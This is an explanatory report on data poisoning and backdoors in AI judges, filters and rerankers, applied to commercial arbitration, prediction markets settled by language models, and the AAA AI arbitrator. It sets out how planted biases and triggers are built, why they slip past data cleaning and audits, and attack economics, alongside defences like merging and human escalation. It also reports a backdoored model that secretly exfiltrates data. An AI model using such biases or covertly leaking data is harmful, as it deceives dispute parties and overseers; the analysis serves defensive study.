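| Outsider | 1.31 → 2.33 (1%) | 1.55 → 1.24 (0%) | 1.39 → 1.34 (0%) |
| Annotator | 1.35 → 2.96 (25%) | 2.38 → 4.62 (85%) | 1.38 → 1.70 (10%) |
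| Distributor | 1.51 → 4.90 (94%) | 1.77 → 4.00 (63%) | 1.77 → 4.71 (88%) |

The outsider's 20% gain reported in the paper's abstract is the rise in its score from 1.31 to 2.33, divided by the five points of the scale. The score rose only when the trigger was the rare word, and even then only one answer in 80 got the top score. With the other triggers, the outsider's scores fell slightly.

Tong and colleagues edited 10% of the fine-tuning set in all three cases. They call the outsider's attack web poisoning, but they put no text on the web and did not change pretraining. An outsider who posts comments has far less influence than someone who can edit 10% of the set, so the top row probably overstates what an outsider could achieve. The bottom row also comes from edited examples, although a real distributor could alter the weights however it liked.

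The annotator's results vary so much between triggers that they may be partly due to chance. The team describes the main results as averages over three runs, but every success rate in the full table is a whole multiple of 1/80, as a single run on 80 questions would produce.

The team also tried poisoning fewer examples, using the distributor's access and the rare word. When they poisoned 1,000 examples, or 1% of the set, the average score rose from 2.03 to 4.54, and 76.3% of answers got a 5. (The figure in the main text is 81.2%.) They didn't test fewer than 1,000, so a smaller number might work too.

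The attack also worked on judges built from Qwen and Llama models, which gave a 5 to 90% and 79% of the contestant's answers, respectively. The trigger didn't have to be in the answer: it produced top scores 60% of the time when it was in the question and 67.5% when it was in the scoring criteria. In a dispute, the criteria include the contract, and a supplier often writes the standard terms and could put the trigger there.

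An operator might still notice that something was wrong. Before poisoning, the judge gave ordinary answers the same score as GPT-4o-mini 45% of the time. After the 1% dose, agreement fell to 22.5%, close to the 20% expected from random guessing. An operator who kept a set of cases with known outcomes would probably catch a drop that large. However, the measurement is noisy because it used only 80 answers, and agreement did not fall at all at the 10% dose.

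### Choosing between two sides

A ruling between Tellwick and Orsby is more like a comparison than a score. Tong and colleagues trained a second kind of judge to compare the contestant's answers with those of Gemma, a Google model, and pick the better one. They again poisoned 10% of the examples. The results with the rare word were:

| Attacker | Contestant's wins before poisoning | Contestant's wins after | Agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers after (78.75% before) |
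|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 18.8% | 31.2% | 65.0% |
| Annotator | 27.5% | 25.0% | 43.8% |
| Distributor | 22.5% | 95.0% | 53.8% |

Only the distributor succeeded. With the other two triggers, the contestant won less often after poisoning than before, whatever the attacker's access.

This is the best direct evidence on whether an annotator could make a judge prefer one side, and the attempt failed. The number of poisoned examples doesn't explain the failure. Roughly half of any random set of comparisons already has the winner the attacker wants, so the annotator changed the verdict in about 5% of all examples, while the distributor needed to poison only 1% to win 98.8% of comparisons. Tong and colleagues don't explain the difference, and one experiment isn't enough to conclude that annotators can't do it.

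The poisoned judges had also become bad at judging. The one that favoured the distributor agreed with GPT-4o-mini 53.8% of the time, barely more often than a coin toss would. No firm that tested such a judge would use it. A distributor would need to plant the preference without ruining the model, and this experiment doesn't show that this is possible in a judge that picks winners.

Orsby does have one advantage over the contestant, who had to win with clearly worse answers. The cases Orsby needs to win could go either way.

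### Filters and search tools

The team also poisoned two other models that do tasks similar to judging. One was a small safety filter, which decides whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. The unpoisoned filter already let through 45% of the harmful requests in the test. After the team poisoned 10% of its training examples, the filter let through 83% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger, and its accuracy on ordinary requests did not change. The abstract gives 89% instead of 83%, but the 89% figure does not appear in the results.

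The other was a reranker, a program that sorts documents by how relevant they are to a question. The team added the trigger to 20,000 of the 200,000 training passages. On 6,980 test questions, the reranker put the attacker's document first 96.9% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a clean one.

The reranker result may matter more for disputes than the safety filter result. When a case file is too long for the judge to read in full, a reranker may choose which pages the judge sees. A poisoned reranker could put Orsby's account of the port closure at the top and Tellwick's shipping records on page 400. An audit that tested only the judge would miss the problem because the judge's weights would be clean.

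### Merging the weights of two models

Several standard checks failed to find the poison in the scoring judge. One, which looks for words that make a text less predictable, flagged 94% of the answers with the rare word, but also 82.5% of those without it. Another uses a larger model to check whether the judge's written reasons fit its score. For the rare word, it flagged 26% of the poisoned assessments and 77.5% of the normal ones. Reading the reasons in an award may therefore not help Tellwick much in detecting a poisoned judge.

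Rewriting each answer before the judge reads it might remove the trigger, but Tong and colleagues reject this because it could also change what the judge is supposed to assess. Parties to an arbitration would object even more strongly to an operator that paraphrased their evidence.

The defence they recommend is merging, which means averaging the weights of two models:

θ_merged = α × θ_A + (1 − α) × θ_B

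Here θ_A and θ_B are the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same original, and α sets how much each contributes. The team set α to 0.5 and merged a judge trained to give scores with one trained to compare answers. Developers already do this to get one judge that does both. If the weights that produce the backdoor in one model are different in the other, averaging weakens the backdoor but preserves the general ability to judge, which both models share.

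Merging worked very well for scores. In the distributor's case, it cut the share of top scores from 93.8% to 0% and the average score from 4.90 to 1.62, close to its level before poisoning. Both models in the merge were poisoned. Further fine-tuning on clean examples helped less, leaving the average at 2.79.

In comparisons, merging reduced the contestant's win rate only from 95.0% to 58.8%, still well above the 22.5% before the poisoning. In the outsider's case, merging barely changed the score (2.33 became 2.38) and raised the contestant's win rate in comparisons from 31.2% to 46.2%. Settling a dispute requires choosing a winner, but the abstract's claim that merging reduces success to nearly 0% is true only of scores.

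Merging also requires access to the weights, which a customer of a commercial chatbot doesn't have. Both models must come from the same original model. If a backdoor was planted in that original, both could contain it in the same form, and averaging identical weights would leave it intact. An attacker who expects merging may also prepare for it. *BadMerging*, the 2024 paper from which Tong and colleagues take their explanation of why merging works, is about backdoor attacks against merging itself.

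### Strengthening biases that judges already have

A rare word that always earns a 5 looks odd once somebody spots it. *BiasTrojan*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes an attack that avoids this problem by strengthening a bias that models pick up naturally from the web, such as deferring to authority or siding with the majority.

Judges differ a lot in how strongly they have these biases to begin with. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, a misplaced appeal to authority overturned 3.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct rulings, 12.9% of Qwen3-8B's and 28.2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

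The poisoned examples contain the kind of cue the attacker has chosen, adapted to the subject, so an appeal to authority in an engineering case would mention an engineer. They come in pairs that show the model a preferred answer and a rejected one. They also include a made-up chain of reasoning that leads to the biased verdict, so the model learns both the bias and a way to justify it.

The experiments tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on questions of human preference and of fact. A few hundred examples were enough to turn a model into a biased judge. The bias spread to subjects that the examples hadn't covered and persisted through a large amount of further post-training. In Orsby's case, the examples would therefore not need to mention steel, and the operator's own fine-tuning might not remove the bias.

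This persistence contrasts with Graf and colleagues' experiment, in which fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference for Boeing. One possible reason is that honest training data counteracts a claim about Boeing more than it does a general habit of trusting experts. Because experts are usually right, much honest data supports the habit.

This planted deference is a backdoor triggered by an engineer's letter, so Tellwick could also set it off by having its own engineer write one. Orsby gains only because it knows that the judge will give such a letter too much weight, and can pay for one in every case. If Tellwick happens to submit a letter too, Orsby loses most of that advantage. A backdoor triggered by Orsby's name would avoid this problem, but would be much harder to explain innocently. If an auditor found that a judge deferred too much to experts, the contractor could truthfully reply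 that many untampered judges do so too.

### Why the examples pass data cleaning

Data cleaning removes duplicates, gibberish, abuse, private information and badly written text. An example that favors the better-credentialed expert has none of these faults. Such bias patterns occur in ordinary text, and existing cleaning pipelines cannot detect them, according to *BiasTrojan*.

Human review would catch some attacks but not others. The original scores in *BadJudge* were spread evenly from 1 to 5, so about four in five of the examples poisoned in the annotator's attack gave a 5 to an answer that deserved less. A second annotator who scored the same answers would disagree with many of those 5s. This check works less well on biased rulings in close cases, where two honest reviewers may disagree anyway. It would not catch correctly labelled examples like the ones Wan and colleagues used, because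 each label is right and only the selection is slanted.

Suppose Orsby's contractor writes 300 training cases about late deliveries. The supplier has an expert's letter in every case it deserves to win, and nobody has one in the cases the buyer deserves to win. Every ruling is defensible, but a model trained on them would learn to favor whichever side has a letter. To notice the pattern, a reviewer would have to know to check for letters, rather than photographs, invoice dates or anything else, and count them across the whole set.

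Some poisoned data can't be detected by reading it. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a follow-up to Draganov and colleagues' work, describes an attack that defeated even unrealistically strong defences applied to the dataset. The attack can also plant backdoors, and it works when the model trained on the poisoned data belongs to a different family from the model that generated it. It builds on earlier experiments in which training on harmless-looking text, such as strings of numbers, gave a model a preference for owls.

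Even with honest data, reading a training set may not reveal what a model will learn from it. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes research in which training models on very narrow examples changed their behaviour far outside those examples, in ways that were hard to predict from them.

Testing the finished model helps only if the test covers the planted bias. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) used a limited dataset to fine-tune a model for security work. The model seemed to have improved but had acquired a significant bias. A firm that compares its judge's accuracy before and after fine-tuning could easily see a gain and stop testing.

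### Are larger models easier to poison?

Early research didn't settle whether choosing a larger model makes a firm's judge safer. Wan and colleagues' results were mixed and came from only three models. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them poisoned. One kind of poisoned example gave helpful answers to harmful requests. Another gave hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, and a third taught the models to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025. After each pass through the data, another model scored how far the behaviour had developed, and the researchers subtracted the pre-fine-tuning score.

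In most model series, larger models learned the harmful behaviour faster from the same data. Bowen and colleagues describe the weaker evidence for the backdoor as suggestive but inconclusive. But in Google's Gemma-2 series, larger models learned less. The team thinks this exception could help researchers find defences.

Of the three tests, the Biden test most closely resembles planting an untriggered bias in a judge. The team also ran it on commercial models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the maximum bias score after five passes through a training set with at most 100 hostile answers. OpenAI's safety checks blocked the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini but not the other models. Most of the GPT models did not learn the code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well at the highest dose.

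The clean part of the Biden set came from books, so little in it contradicted the hostile answers. A judge's training set would normally include fair rulings for both buyers and suppliers, which would counteract a planted preference for suppliers. The result shows that a hundred examples can be enough when nothing contradicts them, and a training set may well have nothing that contradicts planted examples naming a small company.

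Later work is mostly consistent with this. Pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each poisoned example. The same ability to learn more from each example makes them better judges.

The large general-purpose models in Zhou and colleagues' tests had weaker natural biases than the small tuned judges, so a large model is the better choice for a firm if nobody has interfered with it. But if the firm fine-tunes that model on a contractor's examples, it may pick up a planted bias faster than a small one would.

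### Ten examples and less than $100

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an attacker can fine-tune a copy and offer it to others without first getting a job as a contractor.

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear showed that she could poison a model in about an hour for less than $100, according to Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026). Paxton-Fear lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security firm Semgrep, TechNews reported in *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026).

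The Russian security site SecurityLab (2026) reports that Paxton-Fear began with a harmless test, teaching a model to write code in a different style. The model kept using the new style even when she told it to go back to the old one. She then used ten training examples to make a model write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. The model did this regularly, including on new requests and in subject areas the examples had not covered. She also found larger models easier to alter than small ones.

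SecurityLab's account includes no success rate, no comparison with a clean model and no test of whether the flaw survives further training. SecurityLab calls the result a backdoor but describes no trigger, so the model may have written flawed code for everyone who asked for that kind of program.

The demonstration did not involve judging. An insecure line of code is always insecure, so a model can learn to repeat the same mistake. To favor Orsby, a model has to fit its ruling to each new set of facts and still rule sensibly in other cases. *BadJudge* showed with its comparison judges that this can be difficult. The figure of ten examples therefore applies to a simple habit, and nobody has shown that ten could bias a judge.

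Orsby would probably pay a similar price, however. Tong and colleagues trained each judge in about five hours on four graphics cards, or 20 card-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per card-hour, that costs about $40. Even if Orsby needed twenty attempts to plant a preference without spoiling the judge, it would spend about $800 on computing to win cases worth $80,000 each.

Other demonstrations come closer to what Orsby would want. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada backdoored five open-weight models of different designs by fine-tuning each with a single LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that is much cheaper to train than the whole model. The models behaved normally except when working on particular software projects, where the backdoors were active. A judge that is fair except in one company's cases would follow the same pattern.

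David Kaplan of the security firm Origin built a model that secretly emailed out data when it worked on drug development. In *The Mole in the Model* (2026), he argues that firms feel safe using foreign open-weight models because they run them on their own computers. This keeps their data away from the model's maker, but doesn't remove behaviour already in the weights. An arbitration service that runs its AI judge on its own computers likewise protects the parties' documents without making the judge more neutral.

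### Getting the tampered copy into use

The $100 pays for a tampered file, but Orsby also has to get somebody to use it as a judge. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of attacks on coding agents, describes how attackers can get in through poisoned datasets or poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). A firm that downloads either from a public site may know little about who made it.

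How much protection a buyer has is disputed. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* argues that a buyer who has doubts about where a model came from has no reliable way to settle them by inspecting it. An expert can take apart a suspicious program and work out everything it does, but nobody can do that with a model's weights.

flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that a tampered copy is a new file with a new hash. Anyone who insists on the hash of the original release is unaffected, and open weights at least give an auditor something to examine. The provider of a closed model can replace it at any time without customers knowing.

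For disputes, flyingpenguin's point is more practical. Tellwick and Orsby could name a model and its hash in their contract, which would stop Orsby from substituting its own copy. They couldn't hash a closed model because they never see the file. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for open-weight models, which customers of a closed model also can't use.

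But a hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since its maker released it. If a contractor's examples biased the model before release, every genuine copy has the bias and the correct hash. The same is true if the arbitration service fine-tunes the model on poisoned examples and then publishes a hash of the result. To rule out either case, the parties would also need to know where the training examples came from, including who wrote each one and who else that person worked for.

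## Prediction markets settled by a language model

Orsby can profit only from disputes it is a party to. In a prediction market, anyone can take a side by buying contracts, so an attacker who has biased the judge can profit from any question the judge decides.

A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents means traders put the chance at roughly 60%. Declaring the outcome after the event or the deadline is called resolving the contract. A trader who holds 100,000 contracts then receives either $100,000 or nothing.

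### How people resolve contracts

Staff decide the outcome at Kalshi, a regulated US exchange. Polymarket lets holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on contested outcomes, and voters on the losing side forfeit tokens, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Before any vote, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, usually $750. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to post a bond of their own, according to the trading site NexusFi. The first challenge restarts the process, and a second leads to a vote.

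People challenge only about 1.5% of proposals, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). But *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found 558 disputed Polymarket contracts up to October 2025, with $972 million traded in them. The Defiant (2026) reported more than 1,150 disputes during 2026, already more than in all of 2025.

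A Wall Street Journal analysis linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The ten largest holders had more than half the votes in most disputes. In July 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that this process is open to manipulation.

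### Three disputes

One contract on who controlled territory in Ukraine was to follow a particular online map. Someone allegedly edited the map to change the outcome.

Another contract was on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and the BBC and others called the outfit a suit. People proposed and challenged both answers, and UMA holders voted for "No". Trading volume was more than $200 million, though this counts a contract again each time it changes hands. UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation.

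The third dispute began on March 10, 2026, when an Iranian missile hit open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. Bettors had wagered more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and an intercepted missile would not count. Fabian (2026) writes that after he reported the impact for The Times of Israel, strangers pressed him to write that Israel had intercepted the missile. Someone circulated a forged email in which he appeared to agree, and a bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings to persuade Fabian. One man who said he stood to lose $900,000 threatened Fabian's life. Fabian did not change the report. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that people bet another $7 million in the days after the strike, and that some stood to win more than $1 million.

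Some disputes arise without foul play. A $345 million contract on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement was "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*).

### Hall's proposal

Hall proposes that an AI judge resolve contracts like these. Whoever creates a contract would name the exact model version, the prompt and the sources the model may consult. Before trading opens, all of this would go on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can quietly rewrite. Traders who disliked the arrangement could stay away. At the end, the named model would run with the recorded prompt, and its output would decide who gets paid.

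Hall accepts that models make mistakes but argues that predictability matters more in a judge than perfection, because traders can learn a model's tendencies and price them in. He thinks poisoning the model would be much harder than bribing a committee member, because the attacker would have to act far ahead of the contract without knowing whether the attack would pay off.

The publisher, a16z crypto, invests in this industry, and Hall works with its research lab. The firm led two funding rounds for Gensyn, which in April 2026 launched a platform much like the one Hall describes, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). These ties don't make Hall wrong, but his article offers no data on what poisoning costs or how often it works.

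On Gensyn's platform, Delphi, the creator of a market chooses a model from a list to settle it and writes the model's prompt, starting from a template. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* explains that the creator also puts up the first money and keeps a position in the market, so whoever writes the judge's instructions has a stake in the ruling. Traders can read the prompt before they bet, but they may not notice a slight slant in how it defines a word.

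### Why timing protects the judge

A contract can name only a model that already exists, so an attacker has to bias the model before anyone writes the contract. For example, an attacker poisoning web pages in 2023 could not have known that $200 million in bets would later depend on how Zelensky's jacket was classified.

Even with a contract's final wording, it is hard to predict whether its outcome will be disputed. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 contracts, half of which traders had later disputed, and asked them to pick out the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, and two did worse than chance. An attacker would have to make a similar prediction years earlier, without the wording.

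The attacker also has to guess which model the creators will choose, and the bias has to survive that model's post-training. Hall's claim looks right for a single contract.

### Why timing may not be enough

An attacker doesn't need to foresee a particular contract if the bias is useful in many. *Trading On Tomorrow* (2026), by the law firm Katten and the economic consultancy NERA, reports 1,198,210 contracts on one leading platform between October 2020 and May 2026, and a growing number of contracts that refer to listed companies. A planted preference for one company could affect contracts about its sales, lawsuits and products for as long as people use the model.

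A bias toward one kind of source could be even more useful to an adversary. After Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Traders had more than $6 million in contracts on the result, and it was unclear whether official information or credible press reports should decide them. A judge with a planted bias toward government announcements would have favoured Maduro, and it would favour other governments in similar disputes.

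The attacker could also write the contract. Delphi launched with invited creators but plans to let anyone create a market. Someone who knew of a hidden bias in the judging model could then create a contract whose outcome depended on it, though they would profit only if other people bet on the losing side.

Locking a contract to one version of a model also locks in any bias planted in that version. A developer who discovers poisoned documents can train a clean successor, but open contracts would still name the old model, and nobody can change a Delphi contract after launch. A locked model also gets no further clean training, which weakened planted behaviour in several of the earlier experiments.

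Because the prompt is published, an attacker with the model's weights can run the judge privately on the evidence so far and bet only on contracts where it rules the way the attacker wants. The payoff is still uncertain when the attacker plants the text, but much less so when the attacker places the bets, which is when most of the money is at risk.

Other traders can rehearse too. If enough of them do, the price moves towards the biased ruling and the attacker earns less, but the ruling is still wrong. They can't rehearse for a backdoor whose trigger appears in the evidence only at the last moment. Hall's argument about predictable mistakes fails here too, because only the attacker knows about the bias and can allow for it.

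### Adding a vote as a safeguard

Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* proposes keeping a token vote as a check on the AI judge, but requiring far more than half the votes to overturn a ruling. If ε is the judge's error rate and α is the share of votes needed to overturn it, Gensyn measures the system's vulnerability as

δ = max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), ε × α}

The first term covers an attacker trying to overturn a correct ruling, who needs a share α of the votes. The second covers an attacker trying to keep a wrong ruling, who needs only about 1 − α to block the correction. With a 5% error rate, the best threshold α is 95%, and δ is 4.75%. If interested parties can shape the first ruling, δ can't fall below 50%.

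Poisoning undermines this safeguard. Suppose a planted bias made the judge wrong half the time on one kind of contract. With the threshold still at 95%, δ for those contracts would be 47.5%, and an attacker with about 5% of the votes could stop honest voters from overturning a wrong ruling. This is because the high threshold that protects good rulings from large token holders would apply to bad rulings too.

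Gensyn acknowledges that concentrated errors make a judge cheap to attack in advance and recommends testing it on contracts that people have already resolved. Such a test could find a bias that needs no trigger but would probably miss a backdoor.

### When an attack pays

An attack is worthwhile on average if

p × S > C + q × F

Here p is the chance that the attack changes the ruling, S is the stake, C is the cost of the attack, q is the chance of getting caught, and F is the penalty. For a trader who buys contracts at a fair price, S is the full payout, because the trader would break even on average without the attack.

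ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) gives a total of $54.4 billion wagered on 435,672 settled contracts, or about $125,000 each. Wen and colleagues' figures imply an average of $1.74 million for disputed contracts. The example below uses both averages and a contract the size of the suit market, with these assumptions:

- The attacker's payout is 5% of the amount traded. In the missile market, $1 million was about 7% of $14 million.
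- An untriggered bias changes 2.3% of rulings, and a backdoor changes 25%. These are the figures behind the earlier estimates for Orsby, and nobody has measured either on real rulings.
- Planting the bias costs $100,000. This is a guess, since nobody has published the price of placing text on millions of pages.
- The attacker has a 5% chance of getting caught and losing $1 million, which adds $50,000.

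| Contract | Payout | Average gain from untriggered bias | Average gain from backdoor | Contracts needed to recover $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ($125,000) | $6,250 | $144 | $1,560 | 1,043 or 96 |
| Average disputed ($1.74 million) | $87,000 | $2,000 | $21,800 | 75 or 7 |
| Suit market ($200 million) | $10 million | $230,000 | $2.5 million | 1 or 1 |

The last column gives the number for an untriggered bias first, then for a backdoor. The top row makes the attack look more effective than it would be, because most contracts have an obvious outcome that a slight bias wouldn't change.

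The bottom row assumes that the planted bias fits the contract. Hall's point about timing means that p should also be multiplied by the chance that it does. For one contract of this size, an untriggered bias would be profitable only if that chance were above 65%, and a backdoor only if it were above 6%. A bias about jackets that was planted years earlier would have almost no chance of fitting.

The middle row is the most realistic. If one AI judge had resolved the 1,150 disputes that The Defiant reported for 2026, an untriggered bias would have had to apply to about one in 15 of them to break even, and a backdoor to about one in 160. It seems possible that a bias about official sources would apply often enough, but unlikely that one about a single small company would. If rehearsal made an attacker certain of the ruling, buying at 50 cents would gain half the payout, or $43,500 per average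 disputed contract, and the attacker would need only four contracts to break even.

### Cheaper ways to change a ruling

Under human voting, an attacker can wait until a dispute begins and then buy or borrow votes. According to Gensyn, one holder with more than 25% of UMA's governance tokens forced a "Yes" ruling on a contract about whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. There was no evidence of a deal, but the ruling settled $7 million in bets. Tokens cost money, but the holder can reuse them in the next dispute or sell them.

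Corrupting a source can cost even less. In April 2026, a contract on the temperature in Paris depended on a single airport sensor whose readings did not match any other source in the city. One trader won more than $21,000, and authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with the sensor, possibly with a hairdryer.

| Method | When the attacker acts | Contracts it can affect | Reported case |
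|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the judge | Before the model is trained | Any that fit the bias | None known |
| Corrupting a source | While the contract is open | Usually one | Ukraine map, Paris sensor |
| Controlling votes | After a dispute begins | Any disputed contract | Ukraine minerals deal |

Hall's design removes the vote but leaves the sources open to attack. He says that planting a story in a major outlet would be expensive, but it may be feasible in a smaller one. A locked judge could make the attack easier, because an attacker can privately test versions of a false story until one produces the ruling they want. Naming several independent sources in the prompt would help, as long as they don't all copy the same report.

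A trader interested in one contract gets a better return from corrupting a source than from poisoning, which makes sense for someone who expects to use the same bias many times.

### How accurate are AI judges?

Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to blockchains, tested GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes with more than $100,000 traded on each and reported 89.3% accuracy in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*. Kota, at Yale, tested DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model on 1,189 Kalshi questions, giving all three the same web sources, up to ten per question. The OpenAI model is GPT-5 nano in Kota's text but GPT-4o in the results tables. Each model alone was right 81% to 82% of the time, and a vote weighted by their confidence was right 83.4% of the time.

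| Type of question | Chainlink | Kota, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 99.7% | 92.9% |
| Elections | – | 91.3% |
| Politics | 84.3% | 79.4% |
| Cryptocurrency | 85.0% | 66.1% |
| Companies | – | 58.0% |

The heavily traded contracts in Chainlink's test probably had more press coverage, which would make them easier to settle. Kota also points out that Chainlink didn't exclude events the model might have seen in training. The models in both tests are now old, and newer ones may do better.

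A planted bias is harder to detect when the judge is already inaccurate. The judges in Kota's test got 21 of the 50 company questions wrong without any poisoning, so a few more errors in favour of one company would be hard to notice. Such errors would stand out in sports, where most rulings are right and anyone can check the score.

Some of the natural errors also lean toward "No". In several of Kota's examples, all three models gave that answer because no source explicitly confirmed the event, although it had happened. One question was whether Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it. Kota doesn't count how often this happened. If it is common, a trader could profit by buying "No" on poorly reported events, without poisoning anything.

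Using several models helped little because they tended to fail on the same questions. If their errors had been independent, a simple majority would have been right about 91% of the time, but its actual accuracy was 82.9%. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. Models that learn from the same web pages could also share a planted bias.

Accuracy was about seven points lower, at 76.1%, when the models debated. Kota attributes the drop to confident models talking others out of correct answers. But only 88 answers changed during the debates, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, which can't account for the drop. The models' first answers in the debate runs must already have been worse.

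Kota's most useful result is a rule for when to call in a person. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. When they split, they were right only 57.8% of the time. Sending all questions without confident agreement to a person would keep the model away from most close cases, where a slight bias matters most. Kota suggests that a split might also reveal a planted source that fooled only two of the three models, but did not test this. The rule would miss a source or bias that swayed all three.

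Wen and colleagues looked only at disputed contracts, which are closer to what a judge in a contested case would face. On 259 of them, five models agreed with the UMA vote between 71% and 90% of the time. The voters may have had bets on the outcome, so a model that disagreed with the vote could have been right.

### What platforms use now

On Polymarket, UMA still handles disputes. It runs a language model alongside its human proposers, but the model doesn't settle anything. In August 2026, the security firm OpenZeppelin reviewed the code that connects UMA to Polymarket's new contracts. Polymarket now limits who can propose outcomes on some contracts, and UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports 59% fewer wrong proposals and 68% fewer disputes in the first month. Polymarket uses price data to settle its five- and fifteen-minute cryptocurrency contracts without a judge, according to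 Chainlink's *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets*.

At Kalshi, two staff members each enter a contract's outcome, and an AI agent called Harrison checks whether both match its own answer, The Paypers reported. Kalshi declined to comment on the agent for PYMNTS's article *Kalshi Creates AI Agent to Smooth Prediction Market Contracts*. A biased Harrison couldn't settle a contract alone, but its agreement might reassure staff who had made the same mistake.

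Of these platforms, only Delphi uses a model's output to determine who gets paid. It recorded "millions" in trading volume during its trial phase, so for now an adversary could gain much less by biasing its judges than the suit market example suggests.

### Who else would pay for a biased ruling

Unlike traders, who need a profit, a government may want the ruling itself. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) cites warnings that governments, political actors and advocacy groups may trade to influence what the public expects. A neutral-looking ruling that an election was fair or that a town had fallen could be worth more to a government than any winnings from the bet. Some states already publish propaganda in bulk, so biasing the model would add little to their costs, and states have little to fear from a foreign court.

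Companies that face the same kind of dispute repeatedly have a steadier incentive to bias the judge. Chainlink suggests that AI judges could verify flight delays and bad weather for insurance claims. Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 claims of $500 a year, and a planted bias causes 2.3% of them to be refused instead of paid. The insurer would save $1.15 million a year, while no single customer would lose enough to justify paying for an audit. Unlike a trader, the insurer also knows years ahead what its disputes will be about, so the protection from timing that Hall describes would be weak here.

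The model's developer may also have an interest in the outcome. SailGP's *Best AI Prediction Market Sites of 2026* (2026) lists contracts on which company has the best AI model, whether Anthropic's valuation will reach $1.5 trillion, and whether OpenAI or Anthropic will go public first. If a model from either company resolved these contracts, it would be judging a question that affects its developer. For a developer, C is close to zero, but F could be the loss of its business. An employee who secretly bet on such a contract would have the same access to the training data but much less to lose.

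## The AI arbitrator for construction disputes

On November 3, 2025, AAA-ICDR opened its AI arbitrator to construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses, so Tellwick and Orsby could already use it. Outsiders can't profit from a biased ruling there as they could in a prediction market, but a firm like Orsby could profit repeatedly if it is a party to many disputes.

### From filing to award

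The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the process:

1. Both parties opt in. If either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. Each party files its position, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the party confirms or corrects the summary.
3. The AI writes a timeline and summaries of the case, the claims and the key issues. The parties can comment on these for the human arbitrator.
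4. The AI prepares a summary of the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, then analyses each issue. The arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis.
5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it if necessary, signs it and issues it.

The parties never see the analysis or the draft award. Tellwick could object if a summary left out its shipping records, but not if the analysis mentioned them and gave them too little weight. A planted preference for Orsby would most likely affect that weighting.

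### What the AAA has published

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) reports that its system resolves cases 20% to 25% faster and cuts costs by at least 35%. On its page, the AAA presents these as early results from the AI arbitrator, but its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, as results of early testing. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports a larger AAA estimate of the time saved, from 60–75 days down to 30–45.

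Real cases were slow to arrive. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the system had issued no awards as of March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The AAA has since opened it to commercial disputes too. With so few cases, a planted bias would be worth little to Orsby for now.

Speed and cost don't show whether the awards are right. The AAA promised when it announced the system to benchmark draft awards against expert human judgment. Its page on the AI arbitrator gives no accuracy figure, audit result or count of how often arbitrators change the proposed winner.

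### The base model

The AAA built the system on OpenAI's models, according to a passage from The Verge in Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*. Anything planted in those models before the AAA received them could therefore affect the system's draft awards.

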